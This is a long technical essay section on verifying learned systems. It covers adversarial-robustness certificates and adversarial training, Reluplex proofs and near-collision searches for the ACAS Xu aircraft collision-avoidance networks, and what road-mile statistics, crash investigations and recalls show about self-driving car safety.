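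Given how demanding these proofs are, it is worth asking whether a job needs one. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue that most applications can tolerate some risk, and they estimate what share of alterations causes an error. If the share is tiny, plain random sampling takes too long, so they split the problem into stages. Suppose that one random alteration in ten brings the network closer to an error, one in ten of those brings it closer still, and so on. If the ninth stage is the error itself, the share is one in a billion, but each stage only requires estimating a one-in-ten chance.

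This works for large networks and seems a sensible measure of the danger from dust on a lens or a noisy sensor, though not of the danger from an attacker.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate establishes that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right. If the network is "confidently wrong" about an image, as Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer for every nearby image. Certified accuracy obscures this somewhat, because researchers compute it on labeled test images and count only the correct answers. In use there are no labels, and a wrong answer can have as large a certified radius as a right one.

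A certificate also doesn't cover new kinds of image. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to put a photograph of a traffic light into one of its ten classes, and the result may still be certified. The proof covers a small neighbourhood around each image, whether or not the network has learned to classify images like it, so it doesn't protect against failures like KataGo's in the ring positions.

Even among small alterations, a proof covers only the kind it was made for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a network with 81.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% for alterations with a total size of up to 36/255. When an attacker could change every value by up to 8, a much larger total, accuracy fell to 21.0%. Neither limit covers rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object. In slides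 for their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues call the usual definition of an adversarial example, a misclassified input within a fixed distance of the original, "Not complete" but "Easy to formalize". They consider the correct definition to be any input crafted to fool the network, which is too vague to prove anything about.

The fixed distance can also be too small to matter. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the distances that smoothing guarantees are typically smaller than alterations people can't see. An attacker who can't change a smoothed classifier's answer may still be able to make it often decline to answer, by splitting the vote almost evenly.

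### A heuristic that has held

Two of the nine defences from 2018 didn't depend on a bad gradient, and the more successful was the version of adversarial training developed by Madry and colleagues. At each step of training, a gradient search looks for the most damaging alteration of each image, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. This doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search may miss the worst alteration. But Athalye and colleagues, who had broken other defences, could not disprove the inventors' claims. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and by 2024 the best defence derived from it had reached the 75.3% in the table.

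Adversarial training tends to make networks less accurate on unaltered images. Across 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, the most robust network classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, against 91.0% for the best undefended one. Protection against one kind of alteration also carries over poorly to others.

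A defence's survival so far doesn't give a statistical bound on its robustness, because the attacks researchers have tried are not a random sample of future attacks. A hundred failed attacks may all miss the same weakness, as the tests of the broken defences did. Attacks also give only an upper limit on accuracy under attack. For the seven-layer network that Melis and colleagues couldn't certify, the true accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 42%.

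Still, this evidence is much better than a clean record against weak attacks. The attackers knew everything about the network, and their searches partly succeeded, so the gradient clearly helped them. The certified networks also provide a check on the attacks. AD-CERT kept 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the proof covers 35.8% of images, so the attacks on that network missed at most about one image in a hundred. They might miss more on networks not trained to be easy to analyse, but this result is a reason to think that the figures for adversarial training are not wildly wrong.

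On current results, adversarial training looks like the better choice for most uses. A new attack would have to succeed on nearly half of the images that the best adversarially trained network now classifies correctly under attack before the network's accuracy under attack fell to SortNet's certified 40.4%. The network would still be far more accurate than SortNet on unaltered images.

The case for a certificate is stronger when a mistake would be serious and a person can take over. If an image's certificate covers everything the attacker could have done, the operator knows that the attacker didn't change the answer, although the answer may still be wrong. SortNet could offer this for at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images, and the operator would have to check the others by hand.

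## An aircraft collision-avoidance network whose behaviour was proved

A certificate for an image covers a small neighbourhood around one photograph, but a proof can cover a whole class of situations when a network has only a few inputs. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, might come too close.

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can continue as it is. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The choice depends on seven numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

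The system's designers computed the best advisory for a very large number of encounters in advance and stored them in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for the electronics on older aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) reports that neural networks trained to approximate the table need a thousandth of the storage and made the system safer and more efficient in simulations.

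The version that most researchers study has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five numbers as inputs and gives every advisory a score. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 fit into 3 megabytes.

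These networks appear never to have entered service, and no flight has been reported to depend on the proofs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues called them an early prototype in *Reluplex* (2017), as did Bak and Tran in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). The networks became a standard test for verifiers.

### How Reluplex searches

Engineers had tested earlier designs in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out bad advisories for every encounter of a given kind. Their method, Reluplex, takes advantage of the simplicity of the network's hidden units, called ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the active case) and 0 if it isn't (the inactive case). Both cases are linear, so once we know which case applies to every unit, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.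 The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then quickly determine whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints.

Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for an input that violates it. For example, the property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex then searches for such an encounter in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, and so is the network's advice. Such an encounter would be a counterexample. If Reluplex exhausts every case without finding one, the property holds.

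A network with two ReLU units is small enough to check by hand. Let the input x lie between 0 and 4, and let

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 3 − x)

y = a + b

We want to prove that the output y always stays below 3.5, so we look for an x that makes y at least 3.5. Neither a nor b can exceed 3, which shows only that y is at most 6. To get a tighter bound, we split on the first unit.

If a is inactive, x is at most 1. Then 3 − x is at least 2, so b must be active and we don't need to split again. If a is active, b could still be in either case. This leaves three cases to check:

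| a | b | Range of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Active | 0 to 1 | 3 − x | 3 |
| Active | Active | 1 to 3 | (x − 1) + (3 − x) | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | 3 to 4 | x − 1 | 3 |

The value of y stays below 3.5 in every case, so the property holds for every x between 0 and 4, including the infinitely many values that nobody will test. If we had claimed that y stays below 2.5, the third case would have given a counterexample at x = 3.5, where a is 2.5 and b is 0, so y is 2.5.

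Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, and splitting on all of them would produce 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of these splits by guessing values and then repairing them. In the search for a y of at least 2.5, it might start with a = 2.5 and b = 0, before checking whether any x produces these values. For a to be 2.5, x must be 3.5. At x = 3.5, b is 0, so the search ends without any splits. When repairs aren't enough to finish the search, Reluplex splits on a unit it has already repaired several times, then works out what the split implies for the others, just as x ≤ 1 forced b to be active. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often made splitting on the rest unnecessary.

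### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
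| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
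| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Katz and colleagues also tested five existing solvers on eight simpler problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The best of these solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

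The two violations had different causes. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table for that input. Simulations had already shown such a disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

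### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but finding one can be hard. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

The proof shows that a network can encode a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false makes them all hold. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough to evaluate this clause:

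1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If all three parts of the clause are false, the inner sum and the result are both 0. If any part is true, the sum is at least 1 and the result is 1. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

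This result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network need not be hard to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex never came close to splitting on all 300 units. But each additional unit that could be in either case may double the work, so success on small networks doesn't guarantee success on large ones.

A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the proof is machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Any lower limit on a verifier's running time that assumed this hypothesis is now unsupported. Verification is still NP-complete, and a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a faster verifier, because translating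 a network into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the time limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violations. The questions included the five checks that Reluplex had left unfinished and the one that had taken it 50 hours.

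The best tool also proved all 194 properties in a set of networks for computer systems such as databases and video streaming. The largest of these networks has 37 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks have at most 308 inputs, and many of the properties require only that the output stay within a given range. On image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the same tool proved or disproved 80% of the properties within 100 seconds each. The tool's developers had proposed these properties and removed the easiest ones. Image networks built as transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder still. The competition used versions with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

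Results for language models are very limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The check tested whether the model's next word would stay the same under small changes to the numbers that represent a text. The method certified 20 of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. Its calculation uses a safety factor of 2 because a factor of 1.5 had produced wrong certificates. Testing found no errors with the larger factor, but because the factor was chosen by trial and error, the result is a well-tested heuristic rather than a guarantee.

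### Gaps between the theorem and the aircraft

A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The ACAS Xu results are less worrying, because three tools agree on the number of proofs and violations, and anyone can confirm a violation by running the network. Agreement is weaker evidence for the proofs, since the tools share some techniques. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a certificate for each proved property.

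Rounding can also make a proof about an ideal network fail for the network that a computer actually runs, as Szász and colleagues showed. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used this problem to fool ordinary image classifiers. They darkened an image step by step until a verifier could only just certify it, and used the verifier to find an alteration that almost changed the answer. Then they added random changes of about two ten-millionths of the full colour range until rounding errors changed the classification. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network's calculations, and it worked in 82 of 320 cases. Against a fast method with larger rounding errors, it worked in half of the attempts.

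Reluplex used rounded arithmetic too, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues limited the errors but acknowledged that their safeguards "[do] not guarantee soundness". Rounding is probably a minor danger for an aircraft, though. Jia and Rinard had to choose their inputs to about the seventh decimal place, and chance encounters will rarely fall so close to the limit of what a verifier can prove.

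Sensor error matters more. The exact version of property 3 applies when the network receives an input distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, which may not be the intruder's true distance. If the intruder is 1,550 feet away but the sensor reports 1,450, the proof doesn't apply. Researchers can widen the range to allow for errors if they know how large the errors can be.

Even with perfect sensors, proving property 3 does little to establish safety. The property also applies only when the two aircraft are flying almost head-on at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. At these speeds, they cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and aviation counts a pass within 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are level with each other, the turn that Reluplex proved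 the network will advise comes far too late to help. Safety then depends on the advice the network gave over the previous minute, and none of the ten properties covers a sequence of advisories.

### Checking the whole flight

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the system as a whole prevents near-collisions. They combined the networks with equations for how the aircraft move. They also assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

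Bak and Tran's method works backwards from every possible near-collision. It finds the positions one second earlier from which the network's advisory would have led there. It repeats this step until it finds no earlier positions or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, it has found a complete flight that ends in a near-collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and angles before feeding them to the networks.

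The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the same flights ended in near-collisions when the system used the original, unrounded networks. In one flight, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

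Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs always avoids a near-collision under narrower conditions, with the aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. But airliners fly slower than this, and when Bak and Tran lowered the minimum speed to 950 feet per second, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

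Rounding the inputs makes a network behave like a lookup table again, but without the storage a table needs. This could be worthwhile for certification, because the method only has to run the network on each rounded input and works for networks of any size or design. However, the network must have few inputs, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as inputs are added.

Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with the aircraft converging in altitude. The average was 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none. After one such batch, the rule of three would correctly put the rate of near-collisions below 2 in a million, even though the system still has the fault.

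These rates also qualify the word "unsafe" in Bak and Tran's title. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision, and the simulation drew speeds evenly from the whole permitted range, although real aircraft speeds aren't distributed that way. Developers usually judge such a system by comparing how many near-collisions occur with it and without it, and by that measure a system that causes a few and prevents many more is a success. No system can guarantee safety absolutely, because a faster intruder that tries to collide can always do so, and any proof about the whole flight must therefore assume something about the other pilot.

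Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. Bak and Tran describe an analysis that could allow for sensor errors and delayed turns, but for a simpler system with smaller networks. It took 227 hours of processor time and covered only one speed for each aircraft. Nobody seems to have proved safety for the full range of speeds with realistic sensors and an intruder that can turn.

### Why a specification was possible

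ACAS Xu suited this kind of work unusually well. It has only seven inputs, and all except the previous advisory are physical quantities, so "straight ahead and approaching" translates directly into ranges of numbers. Aviation already had a definition of a near mid-air collision, and simple equations describe how aircraft turn. The lookup table also gave researchers a record of what the network was supposed to do. The proofs could therefore cover rare inputs, such as unusual combinations of speed and angle, without anyone collecting examples. Despite these advantages, the first version of property 2 was wrong.

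Most learned systems have none of these advantages. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, because there is usually no formula for them. For example, no range of input values picks out the hospital's confidential documents.

ACAS Xu would have the same difficulty if it relied on a camera, because its inputs would be thousands of pixels, and no simple range of pixel values corresponds to "an intruder straight ahead". Researchers have tried to get around this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. They put a second network in front of it to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and angle and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools in the 2026 competition settled all 60 questions about it, with 59 proofs and one violation.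 These proofs apply to a real taxiway only if the generated images include everything the camera might see there.

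## Self-driving cars: what road miles can and cannot show

Nobody can list every scene that a camera might record on a city street, so the makers of self-driving cars can't prove that their cars will avoid collisions. They rely mainly on testing and experience. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, these systems are in service, carrying passengers and driving near other people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has offered the public taxi rides without a driver since 2020.

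### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

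The required distance is shortest if no one dies during testing. After one death, the multiplier in the rule rises from 3.0 to 4.7, and the distance rises to 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

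Crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a reply on an engineers' mailing list, estimates from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to measure the crash rate. Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more deadly than a human driver's. A car that avoided a hundred minor crashes but killed a pedestrian it failed to detect would do well on Bishop's measure.

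### One failure in a billion hours

At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is one per 3.7 million hours or so. The aviation standard is roughly 270 times stricter, since a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) explained why testing can't establish such a rate. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one machine. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would take 34 years.

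Adding a backup doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an aircraft has two separately written programs, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can establish that rate with 300,000 hours of testing. If the programs fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a program, and measuring how often the two programs fail together again takes billions of hours.

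Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what an engineer should believe after a clean test. Suppose the engineer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for a further s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

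A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of going another year without failing. After 100,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running a billion hours without one is one in 10,000.

The engineer may have other evidence, such as a careful design or a good record with similar products. In the simplest version of the calculation, this counts as b extra hours of clean testing, and the probability becomes

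(b + t) / (b + t + s)

If 100,000 hours of tests are to give even odds that the next million hours will pass without a failure, b must be 900,000. Strong evidence about the design might justify that value. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, b must be 999.9 million, so nearly all of the engineer's confidence must predate the tests. Littlewood and Strigini found no kind of prior evidence that could support so strong a belief.

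Human drivers kill often enough to put cars much closer to the first case, where prior evidence can help somewhat. For example, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, such a test covers only the crashes that human drivers have, and driverless cars may have others.

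### Miles driven by older software

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that a small change, such as retraining one learned component, can invalidate every earlier test of the whole system. For instance, the patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early also gave it a new fault.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each version. The company had passed 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and its own total for June is 271.3 million, which is an increase of about 17 million miles a month. Suppose Waymo changed its software monthly and counted only the current version's miles. A month without a death would then show only that the death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

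Discarding all the miles driven before an update is surely too strict, since most of a car's behaviour stays the same. But we can't determine from the statistics how many of those miles to keep.

Vin and colleagues propose testing a car in parts. One of their examples is an emergency braking system with a radar sensor, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The makers of the first two sensors guarantee their accuracy under certain conditions, such as clear air for the laser. The system takes the median of the three distance estimates, so where both guarantees hold, engineers can prove that the result is accurate whatever the camera system does. They can then focus their tests on the remaining conditions, and after an update they need to recheck only the parts that changed. In simulation, this gave stronger statistical bounds than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.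 The bounds apply to the road only if the simulated traffic and weather resemble real conditions.

### Two misread scenes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

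The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Hard braking can stop a car from that speed in roughly three seconds. The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then switched several times between "other" and vehicle. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as "other" at 1.5 seconds, and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds, when it also registered that a collision was imminent. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared, and often as something standing still.

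Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. That delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety management.

Pedestrians commonly cross away from crosswalks, but the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for this. The unstable classifications were only part of the failure, and a designer with a list of ordinary street scenes could have prevented much of the rest.

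The second scene was rare. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit the pedestrian. After stopping, it pulled towards the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a minor scrape with another car. One of the cameras recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't detect that someone was under the car. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would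 have noticed the impact and kept the car stopped.

Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar event with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. A test fleet would need to drive 30 to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. Engineers might have found the problem sooner by asking when pulling over could do harm, but only if they had thought of a person under the car.

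### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes crash figures for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The comparison group is human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo includes crashes that were someone else's fault and counts injuries to anyone involved.

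The counts below follow from the reductions Waymo reports. The 95% intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts and assume the human figure is exact.

| Severity of crash | Waymo cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
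| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The improvement varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because careful driving does little to stop other drivers from hitting a car from behind. According to Understanding AI's review of 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably one in which a wheel came off.

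The data cover injuries and, with wider uncertainty, serious injuries, but they don't yet settle the question of deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires that no deaths occur over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another vehicle. The software could hardly have prevented this, but the human death rate also includes many crashes involving blameless drivers.

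### Which human drivers?

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read 736 descriptions of incidents involving Waymo and other companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

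Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in that period, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Both studies find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different figures for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts its cars use and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that human drivers never report. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and count only crashes in police records. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury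 crashes there, and Teoh and colleagues calculate about 76%. Because the percentage depends on the benchmark, it is safer to conclude that the cars have far fewer injury crashes than to rely on an exact figure.

The average human driver is also in some respects an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating that average doesn't make a car "safe". Sober and attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers of newer cars, and Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

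About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain most of the improvement, because airbags inflate in empty cars too, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

A more basic limitation is that crash rates count only crashes. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it, for example, doesn't appear in them. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The mileage comes from Waymo itself, and no national rule requires any company to report it. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

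### Repairs that didn't hold

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off again before the lights went out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) mentions 19 such incidents that the Austin school district had documented.

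Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, and the NTSB is investigating further incidents from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after the update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

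A similar problem arose on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because some had driven into closed construction zones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one over the closed lanes and one because some cars failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488.

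The closed-lane incidents do not affect the table of crash rates, because Waymo reported no injuries from them and the table excludes freeways. Both problems involved scenes that engineers could describe in a sentence, yet the cars still mishandled them after several hundred million miles of experience.

### Why cities let the cars drive

Despite all this, it seems reasonable to accept driverless cars without a proof. One car can kill several people, but not the population of a city. Most serious failures are also easy to notice, because they leave damage, injuries and witnesses, and the authorities can then stop the fleet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the dragging, and Cruise soon halted its driverless cars everywhere. We can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, and few other learned systems have a human baseline. Human drivers were involved in more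 than 30,000 deaths a year in the United States when Kalra and Paddock wrote, so people also die while we wait for a better car.

These conditions don't hold perfectly, because failures are visible only if companies report them honestly. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had played regulators a video of the accident without mentioning the dragging, which a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing.

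Critics can also object that a good average may hide new kinds of failure. A pedestrian whom a car drags along the road gains nothing from the crashes that other cars avoided. One reply is that new kinds of injury still count toward the total, and the total matters to a person who doesn't know which kind they might suffer. More miles also make it possible to examine individual kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, a number compatible with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many. Waymo's larger record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected. For companies that don't publish their mileage, researchers can at least compare the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does.

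The objection about shared faults is harder to answer. A careless driver endangers the people around one car, but every car in Waymo's June recall had the same fault (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Shared software also means that one repair can reach every car, while human drivers have to learn separately. That helps if the repair is good and the fault causes trouble in one car at a time, but not if something sets off the same fault everywhere at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The stopped cars could do limited harm, but a bad update or a cyberattack might leave thousands of cars moving.

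Past crash rates are almost no help in predicting a failure that affects many cars at once, because such a failure may happen once or never. A company can reduce the danger by releasing each new software version to a small part of its fleet first, so that a fault in the update affects few cars before someone notices. This would not catch a fault that every version shares and that only a blackout reveals.

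## Language models: putting a number on rare harmful outputs

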